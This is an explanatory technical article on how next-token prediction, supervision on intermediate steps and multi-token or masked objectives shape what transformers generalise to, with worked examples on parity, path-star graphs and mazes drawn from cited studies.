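# How training objectives shape what transformers generalise to: next-token prediction and supervision on intermediate steps

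## What a training objective is, and what it means to generalise

A transformer is a type of neural network. When used as a language model, it takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits or other symbols) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which number from tens of thousands in small experimental models to many billions in commercial ones. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower a quantity called the loss. The training objective is the rule for computing the loss. It determines which outputs count as correct, what input the model has when it produces them, and how much weight each error gets.

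A training objective rarely determines a single solution. A network can fit a finite set of examples by storing them, by exploiting a regularity that happens to hold among them, or by carrying out the process that generated them. All three can give the same loss on those examples but different results on new data. Much of the research on which solution a transformer learns concerns two objectives that overlap heavily: ordinary next-token prediction and supervision on the intermediate steps of a worked solution.

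### The next-token loss

Next-token prediction trains a model to assign high probability to each token given the tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the objective for a prompt p followed by a correct response r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. Training looks for the parameters that maximise, on average over the data, the sum

log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

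The loss is this sum with its sign reversed. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and about 0.11 if the model gave it 90%.

During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the correct response, even if it would have produced different ones itself. This is called teacher forcing. In use there is no correct response, so the model generates a token, appends it to its input and generates the next one, which is called autoregressive inference. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the two must be distinguished because they fail in different ways. A model that errs on 1% of tokens when all the earlier ones are correct will make a mistake somewhere in a 200-token response more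 than 86% of the time. That failure happens at inference, and a procedure that checks the output and backtracks might repair it. Such a procedure doesn't help if teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor, which is what Bachmann and Nagarajan found on a path-finding task.

A tempting defence of next-token prediction appeals to the chain rule of probability. Any distribution over sequences factors into next-token probabilities,

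P(r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂),

and likewise for longer sequences. So for any distribution whatever, there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly. This is true, but it is a fact about what such predictors can represent, and it leaves open whether training will find the right one. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, make the same separation: a class of models may be able to express a computation, and this tells us little about whether anyone can learn it efficiently from data.

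The existence claim is also weaker than it looks, because computing the right next-token probabilities may be infeasible. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a number followed by its prime factors, which *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also works through. An ordinary program can easily produce such a text by choosing two large primes and then multiplying them. But a left-to-right predictor has to get from the product to the factors, which requires factoring a large number, and no efficient conventional algorithm for that is known.

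*The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that the next-token objective, applied to a finite training set, pulls the model towards the distribution of that set and away from the wider distribution that researchers want it to learn. With enough capacity and training, a model could minimise the objective by reproducing the training sequences at their observed frequencies. If it generalises, the explanation must therefore include factors outside the objective's formula, such as the architecture, the size of the dataset and when training stops.

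### One problem with two targets

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string 1, 0, 1, 1 contains three ones, so its parity is 1. Under answer-only training, the model receives the four bits and has a single target, the token 1. Under step supervision, its target is the running parity after each bit, which gives the sequence 1, 1, 0, 1. The last token is the answer, and the earlier tokens form the trace, the written record of the steps.

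| Training | Input | Target | What links them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | parity of all four bits |
| Step supervision | 1 0 1 1 | 1 | copy the first bit |
| | 1 0 1 1, then 1 | 1 | combine 1 with the second bit, 0 |
| | 1 0 1 1, then 1 1 | 0 | combine 1 with the third bit, 1 |
| | 1 0 1 1, then 1 1 0 | 1 | combine 0 with the fourth bit, 1 |

Combining two bits here means outputting 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Training on the answer alone and training on a reasoning trace followed by the answer use the same loss. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical transformers both ways. They write the answer-only objective as log P(answer | question) and the other as log P(trace | question) + log P(answer | trace, question), which is the same next-token sum taken over a longer response. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues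 (2025) make the same distinction in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, where they analyse learning with the trace observed and with the trace hidden. The hidden case is usually called end-to-end supervision, as in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026).

Supervising the intermediate steps changes the function the model has to fit. When the model is trained only on the answer, flipping any one of the four bits flips the target, so the model can't ignore any of them. This sensitivity is part of why parity over long strings is notoriously hard to learn with gradient-based training. With intermediate steps, each running parity depends on at most two bits. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes a chain of thought as a series of smaller classification problems, one per token.

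The step-supervised model also does more computation at inference, since it generates four tokens to reach its answer, and its errors can affect the tokens that follow. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that the training loss uses the true earlier tokens, while the trained model conditions on tokens it generated itself. If the model outputs 0 for the second running parity and then applies the rule correctly, it will produce 1, 0, 1, 0, and the answer will be wrong.

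The phrase "next-token prediction" also leaves open which tokens the loss counts. In pretraining, it counts every token, including those of the question. In the parity example the question consists of four bits, and if these come from fair coin flips, no rule can predict them with an average loss below 0.69 each. The only way to lower that part of the training loss further is to memorise the particular strings. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used questions that require chaining two facts, and tested on questions whose linking entity appeared in no two-fact training example. When the loss counted only the answer, two of the three variants of a model they designed answered almost all of these test questions correctly. When it counted every token, accuracy rose and later declined. Memorising the dataset does not seem to fully explain the decline,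 which remained after they removed the parts of the gradient that depend on the particular training set.

### Three kinds of intermediate supervision

Researchers use "intermediate supervision" for at least three different things, and results about one of them need not carry over to the others.

In step supervision proper, the steps are targets, so training penalises the model for each running parity it fails to predict. The steps are usually also tokens in the output, but they need not be. *ORION* (2026) describes a transformer with extra output modules that decode the state of a simulated process from the model's internal representation. The modules' errors are added to the language-modelling loss, so the steps can be targets without appearing in the generated text.

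Steps can also be given to the model as input. A researcher could hand the parity model the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and count only its prediction of the final 1 in the loss. The model could then use the running parities without being penalised for failing to produce them. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) compares a training method that shows the intermediate states with one that omits them, in small artificial worlds where actions change the state. In ordinary step supervision, as Malach (2023) points out in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, each token is both a label for the tokens before it and an input for the tokens after it. We therefore cannot tell from an experiment that only adds a trace to the training data whether the extra labels or the extra inputs made the difference.

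The remaining kind belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own response and receives a score for it. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, whereas a process reward supervises the steps by scoring each one. Suppose the model responds to 1, 0, 1, 1 with 1, 0, 0, 1. The second running parity is wrong, but another error at the third step cancels it, so the final answer is correct. An outcome reward gives this response the full score, while a process reward would penalise the second token. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on the parity of 50 bits in which the reward went to the final token, so any gains the model made there did not come from feedback on its steps.

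### Rules, shortcuts and stored examples

A single training pair with input 1, 0, 1, 1 and answer 1 is compatible with parity, but equally with copying the first bit, copying the last bit, or reporting the more common bit. More examples rule out some of these candidates, but others may still fit. The generating structure is the rule, automaton or hidden process that produced the data, here parity. A shortcut is a rule that fits the training targets without doing the computation the task was meant to require.

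A shortcut can be perfectly accurate over most of its range. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous three, modulo a prime. Write qₜ for the number at position t. Since qₜ₋₁ is itself the sum of the three numbers before it, a little algebra turns the rule into

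qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄.

This version needs two earlier numbers where the original needs three. It is exact from the fifth number onwards but cannot produce the fourth, because there is no number four places back. Under the standard loss, the models readily learned the shortcut and struggled with the original rule. Chen and colleagues suppressed the shortcut phase by multiplying the loss on that first prediction by 40. The models' accuracy then came to match the original rule at every position, though progress on the later ones was slower. They changed only the weight on that one token and kept the data and architecture the same.

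Memorisation is hard to define because a model that outputs a training example may have stored it or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore divide the information in a trained model into unintended memorisation, which is information about the specific dataset, and generalisation, which is information about the process that generated the data. They estimate unintended memorisation by measuring how many fewer bits it takes to compress a training example with the trained model than with a reference model of the true distribution. If a model produces the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ by doing arithmetic, that does not count as memorisation. Random bitstrings contain no pattern to generalise, so everything a model retains from them is memorisation. As the dataset grows, the total levels off at the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits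 per parameter for the GPT-style transformers they trained. At that rate, a million parameters would hold about 450 kilobytes. Other researchers often use parameter count as a proxy for capacity.

Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, separate the two kinds of fitting more directly. They attach a random suffix to each structured training example. No rule predicts the suffix, so a model that gets it right has memorised it. On their larger datasets, the models fitted the structured part before the suffix.

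Overfitting means that a model's fit to the training data keeps improving while its performance on unseen data stalls or gets worse. Memorisation can occur without overfitting, as when a model stores a few rare strings and still improves on everything else. The two can also begin together. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-style models on 36-bit strings divided into groups, with an even number of ones in each group. When the groups were small, the models first learned to generate new strings that obeyed this rule, and only later began to reproduce training strings. At about that later point, the losses on training strings and on held-out valid strings diverged. In grokking, by contrast, a model fits its training data early and generalises long afterwards, so a researcher who stops training too soon will record a failure to generalise that more training would have reversed.

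What a test of generalisation shows depends on which unseen examples it uses. An in-distribution test draws new examples from the same source as the training data, such as four-bit strings held back by a random split. An out-of-distribution test changes the source, for example to eight-bit strings. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. Pengmei and colleagues gave their models the basic facts about 1,000 entities, but built the multi-step training questions from only 90% of them. When sorting three entities by an attribute, an answer-only transformer scored 100% on entities from the training questions and 18% on the rest. Passing an out-of-distribution test still doesn't prove that a model has learned the generating structure, since a shortcut may also work on the new data. For example, the two-number recurrence would pass any test that left out the fourth position.

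### What would count as evidence

The claim at issue is that next-token prediction overfits as models grow, while supervision on intermediate steps favours learning the structure that generates the data. The two parts are connected because step supervision usually uses the next-token loss. If that loss by itself made larger models overfit, larger models trained with step supervision should overfit too.

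To support the first half of the claim, we would want to see larger models reach a lower training loss than smaller ones but do worse on unseen data, after the same number of passes over the same data. As a control, we would also want another objective that avoids this pattern on the same data and at the same model sizes. Otherwise, the result might only mean that large models overfit small datasets whatever the objective. If performance on unseen data keeps improving with size, or worsens equally under every objective, that counts against the claim. Showing that larger models memorise sooner would not be enough to decide either way, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments on diffusion transformers, which learn to remove noise from data, larger models both memorised and learned the rule sooner.

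Good evidence for the second half would be two models with the same architecture and the same questions that both fit their training data, where only the step-supervised one succeeds out of distribution. Its answers should also depend on its steps, so that changing the third running parity from 0 to 1 changes the final answer. It should also outperform a model trained with meaningless filler of the same length, because a trace adds target tokens and computation as well as content. The claim loses support if the filler works as well, if answer-only training catches up when given the same amount of computation, or if a model that produces flawless running parities for four bits fails at five.

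## How training on correct prefixes produces shortcuts

The most familiar objection to next-token prediction is that errors compound. If only one response counts as right, and a model gets each token wrong with probability ε when all the earlier tokens are correct, it produces all n tokens correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, most 200-token responses contain a mistake. To get 90% of them right, the model could err on only about one token in 1,900. A stronger version of the objection adds that one error makes further errors more likely. Teacher forcing trains the model only on correct prefixes, so after its first mistake the model has to continue from a kind of input that was absent from training.

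Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the calculation of how errors compound but question its premise that teacher forcing makes ε small. In the failure they describe, the trained model gets one crucial token right no more often than a random guess would, even on new examples from the distribution it trained on. This mistake comes at the first real decision, before errors have had time to compound.

### A path with one hard token

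Their test case is the path-star graph, in which several arms run outwards from a single start node. The model reads the graph as a list of edges in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node, which lies at the end of one arm. It then has to write out the path from start to goal. A small example has three arms:

- 5 → 12 → 31 → 8
- 5 → 27 → 3 → 19
- 5 → 40 → 16 → 22

The model might see the edges in the order 3 19, 5 40, 12 31, 5 27, 16 22, 31 8, 5 12, 27 3, 40 16. If the goal is 19, the correct response is 5, 27, 3, 19.

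| Correct prefix in the input | Target | Simplest way to get the target |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | copy the start node from the question |
| 5 | 27 | three edges begin with 5, so find the arm that ends at 19 |
| 5 27 | 3 | find the only edge that begins with 27 |
| 5 27 3 | 19 | find the only edge that begins with 3, or copy the goal |

Only the choice of 27 requires lookahead, and even that is easy if the model works backwards from 19. The only edge into 19 comes from 3, and the only edge into 3 comes from 27, which is next to the start. A model that had learned this method could write the whole path. But teacher forcing puts the correct previous node in the input, so the model can get 3 and 19 with one forward lookup each, without knowing where the path should end.

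Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was stopping when it noticed its trainer's involuntary cues. More data would not remove the cheat, because the lookup gives the right answer on every graph. The cheat links one part of the answer to the next, whereas the usual shortcut links the question to the answer and fails when the distribution changes. The cheat fails even on the training distribution, because at inference the model has to supply the first node of the arm itself.

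The cheat also removes supervision that could have helped the model learn the one hard token, 27. Finding 3 from the goal is the first half of finding 27, but once the model can get 3 by forward lookup, the loss on that target is close to zero and has almost no further influence on the parameters. The loss on 27 remains. If the model divides its probability evenly among 12, 27 and 40, that loss is log 3, or about 1.10. Unless it memorises the graph, the model can lower this loss only by learning the complete backward chain. A partly correct chain doesn't lower it, because one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node.

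Bachmann and Nagarajan turn this into a bound. Suppose the solution is a sequence of l operations, each chosen from |C| candidates, and a mistake in any one of them scrambles the first token. Under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from that token alone grows like |C|ˡ. With ten candidates and three operations, there are 1,000 combinations to try. They also list exceptions. On very short paths, the search is small enough to succeed, and a model predisposed to repeat the same operation at every step would have only ten combinations to try in this example. The path-star task does repeat the same operation, so the bound makes failure plausible but doesn't prove that it must happen.

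### Accuracy at the level of chance

For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. The test graphs differed from the training graphs only in their labels and edge order. They trained a 12-layer transformer, which they call GPT-Mini, from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They also trained Mamba, a recurrent architecture, to see whether the problem was specific to transformers. They generally trained the models until they fitted the training data perfectly. The models that needed less compute ran for up to 500 passes over the data, in case they began to generalise long after fitting it.

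The table gives the percentage of test paths that each model got entirely right. Each arm has five nodes, counting the start.

| Training | Model | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| | Mamba | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Reversed path | GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
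| | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| | Mamba | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| | Mamba | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random choice of arm | | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Under standard training, all three models do about as well as picking an arm at random. With 20 arms, they struggle to fit even the training data. Mamba fails in the same way as the transformers, which suggests that attention is not the cause. GPT-2 Large does no worse than the much smaller GPT-Mini, so these results don't suggest that the problem grows with model size, although GPT-2 Large had the advantage of pretraining.

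Several further tests support the proposed mechanism. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first step, GPT-Mini completed the path almost perfectly even on arms 40 nodes long, so compounding errors were negligible. They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, and it scored 50.2% with two arms and 18.9% with five. The first step is therefore hard to learn from its own label alone, which rules out the explanation that it is easy to learn but the cheat interferes. Once a model has learned the cheat, it has little besides that label from which to learn the first step.

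For the reversed-path results, Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the loss and teacher forcing and changed only the order of the answer. In the small example, the target becomes 19, 3, 27, 5. Each node after the goal can now be found by one backward lookup from the node before it, so the easy rule is also the correct one. Accuracy rose above 98% on all the graphs in the table with up to ten arms, which shows that the architectures can represent the backward method and learn it by gradient descent. Reversing the path puts the intermediate steps before the decision that depends on them, so it is also a simple case of step supervision.

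Teacherless training, a form of multi-token prediction, keeps the original targets but replaces the revealed nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens, both in training and in use. The model then has no revealed node from which to look up the next one. GPT-2 Large learned the task on most graphs, and it learned the later nodes of the path first, as expected if it was working backwards from the goal. In most of the other cases, the models could not fit even the training data. Removing the correct prefix prevents the shortcut but makes optimisation harder than under teacher forcing.

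Other researchers have found the same failure. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that next-token training gave poor accuracy on all four graph shapes tested, which had three or five arms. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a next-token model's training loss fell on a five-arm graph, but its test accuracy stayed at one in five.

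### Frydenlund's reply

The failure is well established on this task, but Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes what it implies about next-token prediction. He trained small eight-layer decoder-only transformers, GPT-style models in which each position can use only earlier tokens. To prevent the models from memorising a fixed dataset, he generated new graphs throughout training, up to 100 million, and used no more labels than each graph had nodes. No run succeeded, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

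The failure appears as overfitting when the dataset is fixed, but it also occurs without overfitting. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models memorised the first step for their training graphs and chose it at random on new ones. Frydenlund's models had no fixed set of graphs to memorise, and their accuracy on the first step stayed at chance even during training.

Frydenlund attributes the failure to too much supervision, which he calls adulteration. Tracing a goal back through three lookups contains the smaller problem of tracing a node back through two, which in turn contains the problem of tracing one back through a single lookup. A model could learn the short versions first and then extend them, but Frydenlund argues that the minimal form of the path-star task prevents this decomposition. Every arm has the same length and the goal is always at the far end, so the first step always requires the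 full chain. Later steps could be solved with shorter chains, but the revealed prefix lets the model use a forward lookup instead.

If that is right, the task should become learnable when training includes the smaller problems, even if the cheat remains available. Frydenlund tried several ways of including them. The percentages below are the share of runs that passed 95% accuracy, averaged over graphs with two to five arms. He usually ran each setting with five random seeds.

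| Change to training | 5 nodes per arm | 7 nodes per arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Hide random tokens in the revealed path | 85% | 45% |
| Name any node on the arm as the goal | 80% | 60% |
| Mix arm lengths, up to the length shown | 100% | 20% |
| Train mostly on branching trees | 100% | 60% |

Hiding tokens changes the prefix. If 27 is hidden in the small example, the model has to find 3 from the goal, which is the first step of the backward chain. Allowing any node to be the goal changes the question instead. A training example might ask for the path to 3, in which case one backward lookup is enough to find 27. In the tree experiment, 90% of the training graphs had arms that branched again, which created further choices at shorter distances from the goal. The test graphs were ordinary path-stars, but the models did better on them after training mostly on branching graphs than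 after training only on path-stars.

The results for renamed goals are the strongest evidence against the original explanation. The model can still find every node after the first with one forward lookup from its predecessor, so the Clever Hans cheat is still available, yet most runs learned the first step. The same holds for mixed arm lengths. The cheat therefore cannot be enough by itself to cause the failure.

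Frydenlund also tried replacing some of the revealed nodes with random ones, as a stand-in for an older technique that mixes a model's own outputs into its training prefixes. Bachmann and Nagarajan had set such techniques aside because they expected them to reduce compounding errors but not to help a model learn the first step. With five nodes per arm, models trained with random replacements solved the task in 60% of runs on two-arm graphs and 80% on three-arm graphs.

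One of Frydenlund's negative results suggests that planning may not be the hard part. Before answering, the models had to write a list pairing the first node of each arm with its last. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the first nodes and put them in numerical order, but they could not match them to the right ends. This matching involves no choices, because the model only has to follow the edges from each first node. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges. Consistent with this, when he kept the rest of the training the same but listed each arm's edges in order, still interleaved with those of other arms, 90% of runs succeeded with five nodes per arm and 40% with seven.

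The remedies are fragile, however. With nine nodes per arm, hiding random tokens worked in 10% of runs and training on trees in 20%. Frydenlund's most successful method, which adds a multi-token loss that ranks the remaining nodes of the path, reached 90% at that length but also failed on larger graphs. Results also depend on details of the set-up. With five nodes per arm, naming any node as the goal worked in 16 of 20 runs in Frydenlund's setting, but in only 3 of 20 when he returned to a fixed dataset, 100 labels and a question placed after the graph. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) similarly attributes the weaker scores of two rival methods to its use of the original 200,000 fixed examples, whereas the researchers who proposed those methods had generated new graphs for every batch.

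Frydenlund leaves open why decomposition is necessary, but he cites a construction by other researchers that rewrites parity as a path-star problem with only the first step as the target. So choosing the first step is, in general, at least as hard as solving parity with only the answer as the target.

The two sets of experiments are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Some models learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the same graphs but changed the target order or the visible prefix. Small models also learned it on small graphs when Frydenlund kept the next-token loss but changed the training examples. The failure therefore comes from the combination of loss and task, since neither is sufficient to cause it alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan's result shows that correct prefixes can cancel supervision that the data would otherwise provide, and that more examples of the same kind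 may not restore it. It does not show that next-token prediction is incapable of learning lookahead.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) introduces a binary-tree task that prevents the cheat, because the revealed nodes do not give away the next one. On this task, models trained on next-token prediction began to learn to plan, as Bachmann and Nagarajan would predict, but models trained on multi-token prediction still did better. The cheat therefore seems to explain only part of the gap between the two objectives.

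### Larger models and less artificial tasks

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested nothing larger than GPT-2 Large, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They conjecture, without testing it, that it may affect stories. A novelist has to settle on the backstory before writing the conflict it explains. A model trained on finished novels sees both the conflict and the backstory before it predicts the resolution, so it could learn to write fitting resolutions without learning to set them up. They did test three-digit addition, where a model writing from left to right has to output the leading digit before it has worked out the carries. The model needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, and reversing the digits of the answer helped a little more. Standard training was therefore less efficient on addition, which is a much milder problem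 than its failure on the graphs.

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking ahead one word, since "an" is right before "owl" and wrong before "hawk". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that small language models failed to plan ahead when making this choice or a similar one between "is" and "are", although they could generally produce the intended word once they had the correct article. Larger models showed signs of planning, and the best of them produced the planned word 30–40% of the time even after the wrong article. Models may learn to look ahead here because ordinary text supplies the decomposition that path-star graphs lack. The same nouns also appear after "the", which provides no clue to the noun, so a model gets direct practice at predicting the noun, which it must do to choose between "a" and "an".

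*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test with longer plans. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on 40,000 planning problems and their solutions, from ten domains used in a 2023 planning competition. Performance levelled off at around 80% on new problems from those domains and collapsed on other domains. This is nearly the reverse of the path-star result, where models failed on the distribution they had trained on, and looks more like an ordinary shortcut that depends on features of the familiar domains. The researchers also fine-tuned the model with a reward from a program that checks whether a plan is valid. The model reached its plateau in half as many epochs but did no better on unfamiliar domains. This is some evidence that revealed prefixes were not the main obstacle, although the experiment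 did not test teacher forcing separately.

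## Training to predict more than the next token

If a correct prefix lets a model skip the hard part of a task, one remedy is to make the model predict tokens without seeing the tokens that precede them. The four main methods are multi-token heads, teacherless training, masked prediction and discrete diffusion. They differ in how much of the correct response stays visible, and therefore in which shortcuts the model can still use.

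### How the objectives work

Multi-token heads change the least. A standard transformer, called the trunk, reads the tokens up to position t, and k output modules, or heads, each predict a different future token from the trunk's representation. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, write the loss as the next-token loss with one more term per extra head:

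−Σₜ [log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + log P(xₜ₊₂ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log P(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)].

After training, the extra heads can speed up generation by proposing several tokens for the model to check. Developers can also generate with only the next-token head, as in *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025). The extra targets then affect the output only through how they changed the trunk's weights during training.

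Each head predicts its token without using the other heads' predictions. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) gives a formula for the method in which the future tokens are independent given the trunk's representation. Suppose a text continues with "New York" or "Los Angeles" equally often. Two heads can assign the correct probabilities at each position and still give half their joint probability to "New Angeles" and "Los York". Generating one token at a time avoids this problem.

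Teacherless training, which Bachmann and Nagarajan tried on path-star graphs, replaces the whole visible response with dummy tokens. For a question p and a response r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, it maximises

log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, $) + log P(r₃ | p, $, $) + …,

where $ is the dummy token.

Masked prediction hides a random part of the response. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, use a version that first draws a masking rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and then hides each token of the response with that probability. If r(M) stands for the hidden tokens and r(V) for the visible ones, the loss is

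−E[log P(r(M) | p, r(V))],

where E is the average over examples, masking rates and choices of hidden tokens. The model predicts the hidden tokens separately, so the log probability is a sum with one term for each.

The uniform rate matters because the model will later have to generate responses starting with every token hidden. At a fixed rate of 15%, training would hide all of a ten-token response about six times in a billion examples. With a uniform rate, every number of hidden tokens from zero to ten is equally likely, so one example in eleven hides them all. Nolte and colleagues argue that left-to-right generation therefore gives the model nothing unfamiliar. This slightly overstates the case, because the model still has to generalise from one pattern of hidden tokens to another. For example, the pattern in which the first five tokens are visible and the last five hidden comes up once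 in 2,772 examples, and the equivalent pattern is much rarer for longer responses.

Discrete diffusion uses a similar corruption in training but generates differently. The masked-prediction models of Nolte and colleagues generate from left to right, one token at a time. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of discrete diffusion that starts from a fully masked response and fills it in over 128 rounds. In each round, the model predicts all the positions at once and unmasks some of them.

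The path-star example, with the path 5, 27, 3, 19 and the goal 19, shows the differences. The Clever Hans cheat was to look up 3 as the node after 27.

| Objective | Path nodes visible when the model predicts 3 | Is the forward lookup from 27 available? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 5, 27 | always |
| Multi-token heads | 5, 27 for the first head; 5 for the second; none for the third | for the first head only |
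| Teacherless | none | never |
| Masked prediction | a random selection of 5, 27 and 19 | one time in three |
| Discrete diffusion with masks | a random selection of 5, 27 and 19 | when 27 is visible |

With multi-token heads, the first head can still use the cheat, but the later heads have targets that the cheat can't reach. The second head has to find 3 without seeing 27, and the obvious way is one backward lookup from the goal, which is practice for finding 27. Masked prediction sometimes makes 27 itself easier to find, because 3 is visible in a third of the cases where 27 is a target, and one backward lookup is then enough. These are the smaller problems that Frydenlund thinks ordinary path-star training lacks. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* argues theoretically that multi-token training finds a circuit that works backwards from the goal, and that next-token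 training cannot. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) proposes going further by injecting the intermediate nodes explicitly, as supervision over several hops.

### Mazes

Mazes are less contrived than path-star graphs because they contain decisions at many distances from the goal. Nolte and colleagues generated theirs by random depth-first search, which opens passages from cell to cell and backtracks at dead ends. This leaves only one route between any two cells that doesn't double back. The model receives the start, the goal and a list of connected cells, and must output the route. Under masked prediction, only route tokens can be hidden.

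For each grid size, transformers with 8 million parameters trained from scratch on 100,000 mazes, for up to 3,000 passes over the data. The test used 2,000 new mazes of the same size, and a route counted as correct only if every cell was right.

| Training | 5×5 | 10×10 | 15×15 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 45.2% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Masked prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

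Next-token training fitted the 10×10 training mazes faster than masked prediction did, but its accuracy on held-out mazes levelled off below 50%, while masked prediction reached 100%. Even on 5×5 mazes, which both objectives can solve, the next-token model began to overfit after about 200,000 training steps. Masked prediction also needed less data. It solved 10×10 mazes perfectly after training on 25,000 examples, whereas next-token training needed all 100,000 to solve even the 5×5 ones.

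Nolte and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the masked objective. In next-token training, the model predicts the same tokens from the same prefixes on every pass through the data. In masked prediction, a different selection of tokens is hidden each time, so for a long route the model almost never gets the same problem twice. This explanation is plausible, but it means masked prediction is partly a form of data augmentation, which could reduce overfitting even if the model got no special practice at planning.

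One of their ablations suggests that practice at looking ahead is not enough. They hid everything after a random point on the route, rather than random tokens, so the model had to predict the whole remainder from a correct prefix, exactly as it does at inference. Yet on 10×10 mazes of a second type, the model got less than 4% of routes right, compared with 98.5% for random masking. This may be because the ordered masks give no practice at filling gaps or working backwards from later cells, but the objective may also have been too hard to optimise, as teacherless training often was on path-star graphs.

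The experiment on model size is the most relevant to the claim that next-token training overfits as models grow. On 20×20 mazes, the accuracy of masked prediction rose from 85% with 3 million parameters to 100% with 8 million. Next-token models improved slowly, with a relative gain in accuracy of 43% between 3 million and 25 million parameters. Next-token training overfitted where masked prediction did not, but the larger next-token models did better on new mazes than the smaller ones.

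The second type of maze comes from earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, who placed walls in 30–50% of the cells at random and found a shortest route with A*, a standard search algorithm. They trained some next-token models on the routes alone and others on the routes plus traces of the A* search, a form of step supervision. Nolte and colleagues trained a masked-prediction model on the routes alone and compared it with these published results. All the models below trained on 100,000 mazes.

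| Training | Parameters | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction, no traces | 8M | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Next-token, no traces | 15M | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Next-token, no traces | 175M | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Next-token, A* traces | 175M | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |

Adding search traces raised the accuracy of a 175M-parameter model on 30×30 mazes from 19.3% to 70.2%, even though the model was still trained on next-token prediction. The masked model reached 85.5% with no traces and less than a twentieth of the parameters. Taken at face value, these results mean that the next-token loss was not the only thing limiting the larger model's accuracy, and that changing the objective improved accuracy on this task at least as much as adding traces.

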